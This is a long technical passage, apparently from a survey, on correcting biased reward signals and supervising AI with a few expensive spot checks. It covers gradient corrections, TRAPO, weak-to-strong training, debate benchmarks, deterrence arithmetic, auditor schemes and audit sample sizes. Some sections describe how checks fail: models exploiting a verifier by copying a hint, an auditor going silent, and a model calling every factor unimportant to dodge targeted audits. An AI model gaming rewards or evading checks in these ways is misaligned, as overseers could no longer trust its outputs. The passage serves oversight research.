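The expression in brackets is perpendicular to g, so for small steps it does not affect how fast acceptance grows. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, as Moya and colleagues assume, the correction adds to the correct answers whatever it takes away from the accepted errors.

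Suppose a model has two parameters. The gradient for correct answers is (0.6, −0.2) and the gradient for accepted errors is h = (0.4, 0.2), so g is (1, 0). The rates of change are:

| Training step | Correct answers | Accepted errors | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| g alone | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| g minus 3h | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| g with the projected correction, λ = 15 | +1.2 | −0.2 | +1.0 |

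Both corrections reduce errors at the same rate, but subtracting h directly cancels all the progress on correct answers. The projected correction takes a larger step because it can use only the part of h perpendicular to g. In this case, errors fall only if λ is above 10, which is large enough to overcome ordinary training.

Theorem 5.1 in the paper gives a guarantee under three assumptions. The probabilities must change smoothly and stay above zero. The checked set must include every accepted error that the model has any chance of producing during training. And the perpendicular part of h must stay large enough, in proportion to the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If s is that share, it then obeys

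$$s(t)\le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}s(0)+\frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right)$$

where κ measures how large the perpendicular part stays and D is an upper limit on how strongly ordinary training pushes towards errors. The initial errors fade, and the bound approaches D/(4λκ). With D = 1 and λκ = 5, that is 5%.

The second assumption nearly requires the developer to check everything. Moya and colleagues point out that a partial set can also work if the checked errors have gradients similar to those of the unchecked ones. In their simulation with a small neural network and a fixed set of checked answers, errors remained common when the set covered only a small part of those errors.

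Random checks can reach every answer, and with the same inverse weighting they give h on average. An error with gradient v contributes v/p with probability p, so its mean square is v²/p. Checking a quarter of the accepted answers instead of all of them therefore quadruples the mean square. The guarantee does not cover this added noise, and a single noisy step can make errors more common.

### The digit task

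Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing digits with pairs of digits, and the model had to apply it to six digits and write out the resulting twelve. The verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those last two digits, so a model that copied the hint would pass.

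The model first learned from examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. Each training run then used 320 answers in 20 rounds. The averages over five runs on new problems were:

| Training | Accepted answers checked | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
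| GRPO with projected correction | half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | a quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | a quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Without checks, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the final answers although almost none were correct. Checking a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 checks per run, compared with 293 for all of them. The figure was lower when half the answers were checked than when a quarter were, but results varied between runs by several points, so this probably doesn't mean that checking a quarter is better.

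Projection mainly made learning faster. When every accepted answer was checked, the projected version solved 85.0% of a separate set of problems after five rounds, while the unprojected version solved 65.6%. By the end, the unprojected version did as well or slightly better at every check rate. The experiment therefore provides good evidence for using checks but little evidence that projection improves the final model.

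The separate correction also works on groups in which every answer passes but only some are correct, where GRPO alone has no effect.

This task is easier than many real ones because the verifier gives right and wrong accepted answers the same reward. That makes b zero in the mixing formula, so even a small share of true rewards favours the right answer. A judge that gives wrong answers a higher reward would push training more strongly toward errors. If accepted errors earned 1.6 and correct answers 1 in the two-parameter example, the smallest λ that reduces errors would rise from 10 to about 20, and the larger λ would also multiply the noise in the estimate of h.

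Nearly all the accepted errors probably came from copying the hint too, so catching one gives the model information about the others. This would be less true if the verifier accepted many unrelated mistakes.

### Training on a majority vote

Developers can also train without a verifier by treating the model's own most common answer as correct. This method collapsed in Wang and colleagues' experiments unless they added true answers.

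The collapse follows from the arithmetic of voting. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. In a vote of eleven answers, the wrong one wins 75% of the time. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, and once the model gives it 80% of the time, it wins almost 99% of the votes. Voting amplifies the error because every answer comes from the same model, with the same misconceptions.

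The same process helps on problems where the right answer is the model's most common answer at the start. Whether training on votes works overall therefore depends on how often the model's most common answer is right.

*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines majority votes with a small set of problems whose answers are known. These labelled problems provide true rewards and are also used to select which votes to trust. After every round of training, the method records each problem's pass rate, which is the share of answers that match the known answer for a labelled problem or the majority answer for an unlabelled one. It then keeps the unlabelled problems whose pass rates change similarly to those of the labelled problems.

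Suppose the labelled problems have average pass rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 over three rounds. An unlabelled problem with rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 has a cosine similarity of 0.999 to that pattern. Another, on which the model gives the same answer 90% of the time in all three rounds, has a similarity of 0.926. The method ranks the first problem higher, even though the model is more confident about the second.

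The paper reports these average scores on six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| 45,000 with majority votes | 38.2% |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 with majority votes | 39.2% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TRAPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TRAPO | 45.6% |
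| 45,000 labelled | 45.5% |

Training on 1,000 true answers worked slightly better than training on 45,000 votes. Adding all the votes to the true answers gave no improvement, and three other ways of rewarding the model's confidence added at most 0.6 points. TRAPO added 3.2 points with the same labels and problems, so most of the benefit came from choosing which problems to use.

The abstract claims that TRAPO with 4,000 labels beat training on all 45,000 on every benchmark, but the detailed scores do not support this. On the six mathematics tests, TRAPO was ahead on three, behind on two and level on one, so "about equal" would be a fairer description. Its lead was larger on three tests outside mathematics, where it averaged 59.7% compared with 57.3%.

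Yang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B. Its performance collapsed within tens of training steps without labels, but kept improving with TRAPO. In another test, they combined 1,000 labelled mathematics problems with 1,000 unlabelled problems from other subjects. TRAPO scored 41.0% on mathematics, close to the 41.9% it would have reached with labels for all 2,000. Using majority votes for the unlabelled problems gave 35.2%, less than training on the 1,000 labelled problems alone.

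In the paper's analysis, the model did much better on the tenth of unlabelled problems with the most similar learning curves than on the tenth with the least similar, so similarity was a useful signal on average for these problems. It does not guarantee a correct answer, because if training reinforces a wrong vote, that vote's pass rate can rise from 0.3 to 0.8 just as a correct one's does. The signal could therefore fail where the model has a consistent misconception that the labelled set does not cover.

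The same group has since combined TRAPO and six other methods in one software framework. In *DE-Venus*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that some configurations using only 10% of the labels beat fully supervised training. In a business application with 500 labels, selecting more reliable feedback raised the score by up to 14 points. That was the best result, not a typical one, and a developer with a new task would not know in advance which configuration to choose.

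### A few good labels or many weak ones

The trade-off between true labels and labels that are easier to get is older than RLVR. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues studied *weak-to-strong training* by fine-tuning a strong pretrained model on labels from a weaker one. This setup stood in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. The strong model often became more accurate than its supervisor, because pretraining had already inclined it towards correct answers. But it did not do as well as a model trained on true labels.

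Unlike that work, *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) considers spending part of the budget on true labels. Mallen and Belrose priced true labels at $1 and weak labels at $0.10, in an imaginary currency, and fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on yes-or-no language tasks. The weak labels came from a model with half a billion parameters. They trained Llama on the weak labels first and the true labels afterwards.

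The table gives the best result for each budget, averaged over three tasks. The last column follows from the prices and the best mix, which the paper rounds to the nearest tenth:

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak labels, as a share of all labels | True labels bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 0 |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 0 |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about 135 |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 980 |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | about 4,100 |

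With a very small budget, there were too few true labels to train on, so weak labels were better. With a moderate budget, weak labels taught the model the general task, and additional money was then better spent on true labels. With a large budget, the model could learn the task from true labels alone. Mallen and Belrose say this last stage starts at about $1,024. In the table, the best mix at $1,025 still includes weak labels, but they would account for only about $42 of the budget.

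With a budget of $257, true labels made up a tenth of the labels but about half of the spending. A developer who knows only that the other 90% of labels were biased might conclude that true labels hardly matter at that budget.

The order of training also affects the comparison with plain mixing, because the true labels came last and so the weak ones could not outweigh them at every step. The weak labels were also mostly right, which makes the problem easier than training on feedback that favours wrong answers.

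The prices leave out the cost of the 8,000 true labels used to train the weak model on the same task. At $1 each, those labels would have cost more than the largest budget in the table. Omitting this cost is reasonable if the weak model stands for an existing group of untrained raters, but a developer who has to build the weak labeller would need to include it.

Some cheap changes improved the results further. With a $65 budget, putting two weakly labelled examples in each prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75%. With a $257 budget, labelling the questions the model was least certain about after the first stage raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. Errors mattered a lot in the labels used for fine-tuning but hardly at all in the prompt examples.

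Larger models needed fewer true labels. On MMLU, even 1,024 were not reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, while 256 were enough to elicit most of the 70-billion-parameter version's knowledge. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum for OpenAI's training service. Mallen and Belrose could not tell how much of this was due to the model's size, because the training service and the model's earlier fine-tuning also differed. These models are now old, and a current one may already have most of the knowledge such a task requires. A few labels may then be enough, because they mainly need to specify which question to answer.

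### Weak-to-strong training since 2024

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, a model trained on weak labels does not converge to the truth as the amount of data grows, so more weak labels cannot replace true ones. Combining two biased sources does not generally fix this. In one of the paper's experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models' labels.

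*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds that depend on the weak model's accuracy and on how well its confidence matches that accuracy. It also warns against training for too long, because the strong model then starts to copy the weak model's mistakes.

Newer methods try to use weak labels only where they help. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer. The method keeps the strong model's own answers for those questions and uses weak labels for the rest, after smoothing them across similar questions. This improved accuracy when a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised one with 14 billion parameters. The method depends on the strong model not being confidently wrong about the same questions as its supervisor.

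Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, filter the weak labels instead. They train a small network to take a weak model's internal activations at the end of an answer and predict whether the answer is right. They train this network on a labelled benchmark, then use it to score weak labels on other benchmarks of the same format, for which the developer has no true labels. The strong model is trained only on the highest-scoring labels.

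In one test, the filter learned from MMLU and selected labels for five other sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Strong model | Weak model | Untrained | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | OLMo2-1B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-0.6B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

For OLMo2, the unfiltered labels gave only 12% of the improvement that true labels gave, and the filter raised this to 96%. For Qwen3, the unfiltered labels already gave 87%, so the filter could add little. Across all eight combinations of models, filtered labels were significantly better than true labels in one, significantly worse in two, and not significantly different in five.

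The filter worked because it found a nearly clean set of labels among many bad ones. The small Qwen model scored only 52.6% on these benchmarks, but 98% of the labels the filter kept were correct.

The filter worked less well on mathematics. When the labels came from a weak model that solved fewer than 5% of competition problems, only 69% of those the filter kept were correct. Yet training Qwen3-8B on the weak model's unfiltered labels raised its score from 18.9% to 26.0%. Training on the filtered labels raised it to 26.6%, compared with 27.4% for true labels.

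The unfiltered labels probably did so little harm because the weak model's mistakes on open-ended problems vary widely. If the label is a wrong number that the strong model never gives, all of the strong model's answers get a reward of 0, and GRPO does not update on that problem. The wrong label then wastes the problem but doesn't teach the strong model an error. A wrong answer that both models often give would be much more damaging.

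The filter also became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved it to a different format, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It needs true labels from a task similar enough that the weak model's mistakes show up in the same way. A developer can test whether the task is similar enough by checking a random sample of the labels the filter keeps.

### Why the label shares differ

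Several of these studies suggest that 10 to 25% of the usual labels are enough, but their percentages refer to different things:

| Study | True labels | Share | Result | Result with more true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moya and colleagues | 72 checks | 25% of accepted answers | 95.2% | 97.2% with all accepted answers checked |
| Yang and colleagues | 4,000 answer keys | 25% of its training problems, or 9% of the 45,000 | 45.6% | 45.5% with 45,000 keys |
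| Mallen and Belrose | about 135 labels | 10% of labels, about half the budget | 77% | 87% with about 4,100 labels |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, OLMo2-13B | labels for another benchmark | 0% of the target questions | 80.9% | 81.2% with true target labels |

The "10%" in the TRAPO paper is a comparison of 4,000 labelled problems with the 45,000 used for full supervision. TRAPO itself trained on 16,000 problems, a quarter of which had labels, so a developer who labelled only 10% of 16,000 problems would not be repeating the experiment.

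In the digit task, a check also marks only one answer, and the next answer to the same prompt needs another check, but a mathematics key marks every answer the model gives to that problem. If the model gives eight answers to each problem in each of ten rounds, one key replaces 80 checks, and 4,000 keys would supply 320,000 true rewards. This works only where a program can compare answers with the key, since an expert who reviews essays has to read each new one.

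The share of problems with true labels is also the wrong measure when the labels train a filter, because the number needed may stay the same as the dataset grows, as long as the errors follow the same pattern. A filter that needs 1,000 labels to learn which feedback to trust would need them for 25% of 4,000 problems but about 2% of 45,000. If the developer instead mixes true rewards with biased ones at equal weight, only the share matters. For the judge with b = 0.6, a million true rewards among three million answers would still be too few.

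Whether the feedback favors right or wrong answers matters at least as much. The digit verifier gave equal rewards to the right and wrong answers it accepted, and Mallen and Belrose's weak labels were right on most questions. Neither result shows that 10% or 25% would be enough for a judge that consistently prefers wrong answers. A developer with such a judge would have to use some of the checks to measure its preference before deciding how many more to buy.

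## Occasional verification in scalable oversight

The training experiments above used tasks with known answers, so the researchers could have checked every answer. But when a model writes security software, a single check may take an expert a whole week. *Scalable oversight* covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge reliably or cheaply. Researchers disagree about whether reliability or cost is the bigger obstacle. If cost is the bigger obstacle, a few verified labels can help a lot.

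### Expensive checks and impossible ones

The blog post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that verification is limited by expert time. If a developer has 10,000 hours of expert time for a million actions by AI agents, experts can spend 36 seconds on each action, which is too little to find a hidden vulnerability in a change to a large program. An expert who read the surrounding code and the agent's full record might find it in ten hours, and the same budget allows a thousand checks of that length. On this view, researchers can label some hard cases themselves if they spend many hours on each, and the question is how much a small number of these labels can help.

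The post concedes that some actions are so subtle that checking one would use up the whole project's budget. For those actions, an unaffordable check is no better than an impossible one. But it argues that much of the danger comes from early powerful models that are not much smarter than people. Such a model could plausibly hide something from a reviewer with 36 seconds, but probably not from a project that spent its entire budget on checking that one action.

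If larger models also learn more from each label, as Mallen and Belrose's results tentatively suggest, it may be best to train them on far fewer labels of much higher quality. But slow checks may leave an agent waiting for approval before it acts, and labels that arrive late are less useful to a model that is still changing.

Leike (2024), in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is more concerned with tasks that nobody can label. Researchers now get true labels by observing an outcome, such as whether a program runs, or by paying someone more expert than the usual raters. He expects both methods to stop working eventually, because there will be no better expert to hire and nobody wants to carry out an agent's plan to learn whether it harms people.

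Leike's evidence comes from Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments. The strong models often beat their weak supervisors, but they hardly did so when the task was to predict which answer people would prefer. If people become the weak supervisors of much more capable models, ordinary RLHF may stop working well. He calls this reasoning by analogy, because people differ from small models.

The two views are compatible because they describe different tasks, but they have different consequences for a developer with a small budget for checks. When checks are possible but expensive, the earlier results still apply, with a higher cost per check. When no check is possible, labels from other tasks help only if the errors follow the same pattern in those tasks, which the developer can't test.

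The cases an expert can check can also be unrepresentative of the rest. Suppose an expert examines 100 random answers, can judge only 80 of them, and finds eight of those wrong. The error rate is 10% among the 80 but could be anywhere from 8% to 28% among all 100, and the answers the expert couldn't judge are probably harder.

### Testing a judge on known answers

Developers can use a few true labels to test an oversight method before relying on it. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Developers can run debates on questions with known answers and see whether the judge tends to pick the correct one.

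Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. A judge who believes everything an AI tells it will be very accurate if the AI is usually truthful, although the judge provides no oversight. They propose the *agent score difference*:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

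Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after an AI has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after an AI has argued for it. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, so the AI gains nothing by telling the truth.

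In a small test on 100 school mathematics problems, the arguing models could use a calculator and the judge, GPT-4o mini, could not. Debate gave the truth the largest advantage. Letting the judge question a single AI gave the truth less of an advantage than having the judge answer alone, apparently because the conversation made the judge easier to mislead. These models are old, and Sudhir and colleagues warn that a method may work only on the kinds of question where the truth is available. A hundred questions are also too few to distinguish similar methods, since telling a judge that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time takes about 460 questions for each.

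Leike suggests a way to make test cases without knowing the correct answers. The developer takes an answer of unknown quality and deliberately adds a flaw. The altered version is almost certainly worse, so a good judge should prefer the original.

This test can be too easy. Leike's former team at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code in which people had planted bugs, and it became much better at finding such bugs. People who had to tell working programs from broken ones did slightly better on average when given the model's criticisms, but the difference could have been due to chance. Leike warns that it is difficult to make planted flaws resemble natural ones.

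Besides correcting the training signal, as in the previous section, true labels can train a model to give answers that are easier to check. In another experiment Leike describes, one model tried to solve mathematics problems correctly and a second tried to solve them incorrectly. Both tried to convince a small verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at spotting wrong ones, whereas ordinary training for correctness made people less accurate. But the model trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than it could have.

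### Deterrence

Checks help the developer deal with whatever feedback the raters give, and they can also change that feedback. A rater who expects checks has a reason to be honest even about answers that nobody ends up checking.

Suppose a biased report gains the rater g, and the developer imposes a penalty L if a check exposes it. With check rate p, the expected penalty is pL, so honesty pays once

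$$pL \ge g$$

If L = 20g, a check rate of 5% is enough. The p in this formula is the chance that a biased report is caught, so if checks expose only half of the biased reports they examine, they have to happen twice as often.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) considers a case in which getting caught also forfeits the gain. The condition becomes p(g + L) ≥ g, which lowers the required rate slightly, to 1/21 or 4.8%. If honest work also takes extra effort h, the condition is p(g + L) ≥ g + h, and the required rate is 7.1% when h = g/2. The paper prints the effort terms with their signs reversed, so its formula wrongly implies that fewer checks are needed when honest work is harder.

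Deterrence doesn't require the developer to work out which raters are biased, but it lasts only as long as the checks continue. At a 5% rate, a million answers take 50,000 checks, whereas a few dozen may be enough to identify a reliable rater. If all raters face the same gain and penalty, the same minimum rate deters all of them, so when that minimum is 5%, a 4% rate deters no one. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) shows a similar threshold for agents who can claim to be a more valuable type than they are. If the budget is below a minimum proportional to the number of agents, all of them claim to be the highest type.

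A model in training can respond to penalties without anticipating them. Suppose an accepted error earns g more reward than a correct answer, and a check subtracts L with probability p. The error's average advantage is then g − pL, and training makes the error less common when this is negative. Deterrence during training is therefore mathematically the same as giving extra weight to the checked rewards.

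### Solver, auditor and judge

If an expert can't look at every answer, a second model can decide which ones the expert sees. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses such an arrangement with ideas from the economics of law enforcement. A *solver* answers questions, and an *auditor* decides which answers to challenge.

Their basic model shows why penalising the solver may not be enough. Let g be what the solver gains from a bad answer and L what it loses if the auditor challenges that answer. The auditor earns c for catching a bad answer, loses f for challenging a good one and pays a for each challenge. Neither can gain by changing its behaviour when

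$$\text{share of good answers} = \frac{c-a}{c+f}, \qquad \text{audit rate} = \frac{g}{L}$$

With c = 1, f = 0.2 and a = 0.1, 75% of answers are good. If the penalty L is 20g, the auditor challenges 5% of all answers. Doubling the penalty to 40g halves the audit rate to 2.5% but leaves the share of good answers at 75%. A harsher penalty would improve the solver's behavior if the audit rate stayed the same, but the auditor would then find fewer errors and have less reason to audit. Agarwal and colleagues also show that learning agents need not settle at this balance, so they propose adjusting the rewards during training.

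For tasks without an automatic test, they propose adding a *judge*, such as a human expert or a debate. The judge checks every answer the auditor flags, and each unflagged answer with a small probability. Suppose the solver gives 10,000 answers, of which 2,000 are wrong. The auditor flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, and the judge checks 5% of the rest:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
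|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and all checked | 1,200 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 7,200 |
| Not flagged, but checked at random | 40 | 360 |

The 400 random checks find only 40 of the 800 errors the auditor missed. But they let the developer estimate the total number of missed errors, using the weights described earlier for uneven checks. They also give the auditor an incentive to keep looking, because the developer can penalise it for each miss the checks expose.

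They also protect against an auditor that stops flagging anything. In the example, a wrong answer reaches the judge 62% of the time, so a penalty of 1.6 times the gain is enough to deter it. If the auditor goes silent, that falls to 5% and the penalty has to be 20 times the gain. A developer who wants deterrence to survive a silent auditor must therefore set the penalty by the random check rate alone. (If the judge makes mistakes, the penalty has to be larger still.)

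Agarwal and colleagues have not yet tested this scheme. Their experiments used programming tasks, and they ran the true tests on every answer. Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model acted as solver and auditor. The solver could decline to answer, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug. A separate algorithm chose among eight sets of rewards as training went on.

With these adaptive rewards, the share of all samples that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It stayed near 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards and when the solver trained alone. One fixed set led to the failure that the basic model predicts, in which the solver improves until the auditor has little incentive to keep checking. By the middle of training, the auditor was declining to challenge 99.7% of the time.

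Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the adaptive method gave wrong programs on 56.75% of tasks, compared with 84% for a fixed reward based on correctness. But it also solved fewer tasks. The solver chose sensibly when to decline. When forced to answer the tasks it had declined, it failed 99% of them, compared with 85% of all tasks. Each method was trained only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

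Organisations could use a similar mixture of targeted and random checks on their own staff. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors test whether researchers still understand the work their AI systems produce. The auditors would choose most cases using their own judgement or in response to warning signs, and some at random. If researchers fail to understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand 5% of it, 90 random audits are needed for the same chance.

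### Spot checks and peer prediction

A developer could try to motivate raters without checking their work by paying them when they agree with one another. *Peer prediction* is a family of such payment rules, designed so that honest reporting is each rater's best choice if the others are honest too. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows how these rules can fail, using the example of students who grade each other's essays.

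Reading an essay carefully takes more effort than checking its length. If all the students grade by length, they agree and collect their rewards without reading anything. The payment rule depends only on the grades, so it rewards this agreement just as it would reward agreement about quality. Gao and colleagues prove that no such rule can guarantee that honest grading is the most rewarding outcome for the students, unless its designer already knows how their honest opinions are distributed. Paying for agreement can therefore create a biased majority where there was none.

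Their alternative is to have a teaching assistant grade some of the essays. A student whose essay the assistant checks earns a reward that depends on matching the assistant's grade. Otherwise, the student gets a fixed reward. If careful work costs the student e, and raises the expected reward on a checked essay by d, careful work pays once

$$p \ge \frac{e}{d}$$

Suppose essays pass or fail equally often, a careful student is right 80% of the time, and a student who looks only at length is right 50% of the time. A match earns 1 point, and the effort of careful reading is equivalent to losing 0.03 points. Then d = 0.3, and checking 10% of essays is enough, whatever the other students do.

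Combining the two methods requires more checks than checking alone, because the checks must outweigh the reward for going along with the group as well as the effort of careful grading. Suppose students earn a point for matching another student whenever there is no check. Students who grade by length always match each other, while two careful students match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The assistant must now check at least 56% of essays for careful grading to leave everyone better off. Under mild assumptions, Gao and colleagues prove that adding any of the peer-prediction rules they examined can never lower the required rate.

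The result assumes that points cost the teacher nothing, so it doesn't show which method is cheaper when the rewards are money. It also concerns only motivation, so comparing raters can still be a good way to decide which answers to check, as in the pruning method, provided nobody gets paid for agreeing.

### Known answers and rare events

Checks can change raters' behaviour in ways the developer doesn't intend. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied people who look for cancerous "blast" cells in images of white blood cells. People tend to miss these cells when they are rare. In earlier data from student volunteers, individuals missed 51.1% of the blasts when only 10% of the images showed one, and the majority vote of seven people missed even more, the same reversal as in the voting table near the beginning.

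The field experiment used 290 participants on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for small prizes. A third of the images had known answers. Participants got feedback only on these images, and their scores on them determined who won. Of the other two-thirds, 20% showed blasts in every condition. The conditions differed only in whether blasts made up 20% or 50% of the known-answer images, and in whether participants gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

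When 20% of the images with known answers showed blasts, individual labellers missed about 35 to 40% of the blasts in the other images and mistook 10 to 15% of the healthy cells for blasts. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer blasts but mistook more healthy cells for blasts, although the other images contained no more blasts than before. The change carried over to the combined labels and to image classifiers trained on them.

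Participants may have learned from the feedback to expect more blasts, or they may have responded to the prizes. Someone who always answers no scores 80% on the first set of known answers but only 50% on the second. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the same images provided both the feedback and the scores.

The researchers also used the known answers to correct the labels afterwards. When participants gave probabilities, the corrected value f(p) came from the reported probability p by

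$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\beta$$

with α and β chosen to fit the known answers. Correcting each person separately made things worse in the 20% condition, where individuals then missed about 60% of the blasts. Each person's correction rested on only a modest number of known answers. Applying a second correction to the average of nine people's probabilities worked much better. In a thousand images with 200 blasts, the combined labels would then miss about 18 blasts and raise about 24 false alarms. The combined yes-or-no labels missed 28% of the blasts, or 56 of the 200.

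Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known-answer questions. One has the same mix as the real data and measures accuracy. The other provides the feedback, and the developer chooses its mix according to how costly misses and false alarms are. Their evidence shows that a developer can't assume known-answer questions leave the other labels unchanged, but it comes from one task and two mixes, so it doesn't establish that half is the best share in general.

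### When deterrence fails

Deterrence needs a large enough penalty, and developers often can't impose one. A crowd worker can lose a day's pay and access to the platform, but not much more. If the largest possible penalty is five times the gain from a biased report, the developer has to catch 20% of biased reports to deter them. If the largest penalty is smaller than the gain, even checking every report won't deter bias. One-off harms are especially hard to deter because the gain may be larger than any penalty.

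Training algorithms can also limit the effect of penalties. Because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, subtracting 200 points from one answer can have the same effect as subtracting 20. A developer who relies on rare checks with very large penalties would have to apply the penalty outside this rescaling.

Deterrence also fails if the source can tell which cases the developer will check. Suppose the check rate is 5%, but a rater recognises four out of five checks and answers those honestly. Among the remaining cases, the chance of a check is about 1%, so the penalty must be 96 times the gain to deter a dishonest answer, instead of 20 times. In the scheme with a judge, Agarwal and colleagues therefore choose the random checks only after the solver and auditor have finished, and hide the choice from both.

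A source can even influence which of its claims are checked. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that reports how much each part of a question affected its answer. To check one part, the developer changes it a few times and counts how often the answer changes. A few trials give only a rough estimate, so even an honest report loses some points when the developer checks it. If the developer concentrates these checks on the parts the model calls important, the model can avoid the loss by calling everything unimportant.

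Zhang and colleagues calculated that, under this rule, a perfectly self-interested model would report the true influence of 63.1% of the parts and report zero for the rest. If the developer chose 10% of the checked parts regardless of the report, while keeping the total number of checks the same, about 98% of the reports would be truthful. Some checks therefore need to be random, both to deter false reports and to find errors that targeted checks would miss.

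Given a table of the expected reward for each possible report, five language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families nearly always chose the most rewarding one. They were much less likely to do so when they had only a description of the rule. A developer therefore can't assume that simply telling a deployed model about checks will make it more honest. The prospect of a check affects the model's behaviour only if it works out the consequences or has learned them in training.

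People who believe their own mistakes don't respond as intended either. A rater with a medical misconception gains nothing by giving the wrong answer and would gladly give the right one. A penalty may persuade that rater to research more, but the non-experts in Recchia and colleagues' study became more confident in wrong answers after researching them. For errors like these, the developer has to use the checks to correct the feedback or find a better source.

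## Errors too rare to find and checks that are wrong

Most of the check counts so far assume that errors are common enough for checks to find and that verified labels are correct. A developer may not be able to rely on either assumption.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a developer checks n random answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were ε, the chance of this would be (1 − ε)^n, which falls to 5% when ε is about 3/n. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. If the developer finds one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

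| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed if all are clean | Checks needed if one finds an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,700,000 |

At an hour per check, 30,000 checks would take one physician about 15 years. If a smaller audit of 300 answers finds no errors, nearly 10,000 answers in a million could still be wrong.

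### The Verification Tax

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) studies the related problem of telling whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 99.9%, and the developer wants to know if its accuracy is only 99.8%. In 1,000 checks, the developer would expect one error if the accuracy is 99.9% and two if it is 99.8%. Treating two or more errors as a warning would give a false alarm 26% of the time and miss the problem 41% of the time. With 10,000 checks, the expected numbers are ten and twenty, and a threshold of fifteen errors lowers both rates to about 10%.

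Wang proves that with m checks and an error rate of ε, no method can guarantee an average error below a constant times √(ε/m). A developer therefore needs on the order of 1/ε checks to detect a gap as large as the error rate itself, and the number of checks required by the 3/n rule grows at the same rate.

Measuring the gap at every level of confidence can take many more checks. A model may be overconfident at one level and underconfident at another, so the developer has to estimate the gap at each level separately. With random checks, Wang's bound for a gap of size ε is about L/ε² checks, where L limits how quickly the gap can change from one confidence level to the next. For ε = 0.001 and L = 1, that is a million checks instead of a thousand.

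According to Wang, *active querying*, in which the developer chooses which confidence levels to check, brings the number back down to about 1/ε. But the proof wrongly assumes that a gap that can't change quickly can't stay close to zero over a wide range of confidence levels. A limit on how steep a function can be still allows it to be completely flat. Tests on three models fit the claim, so it may still be true.

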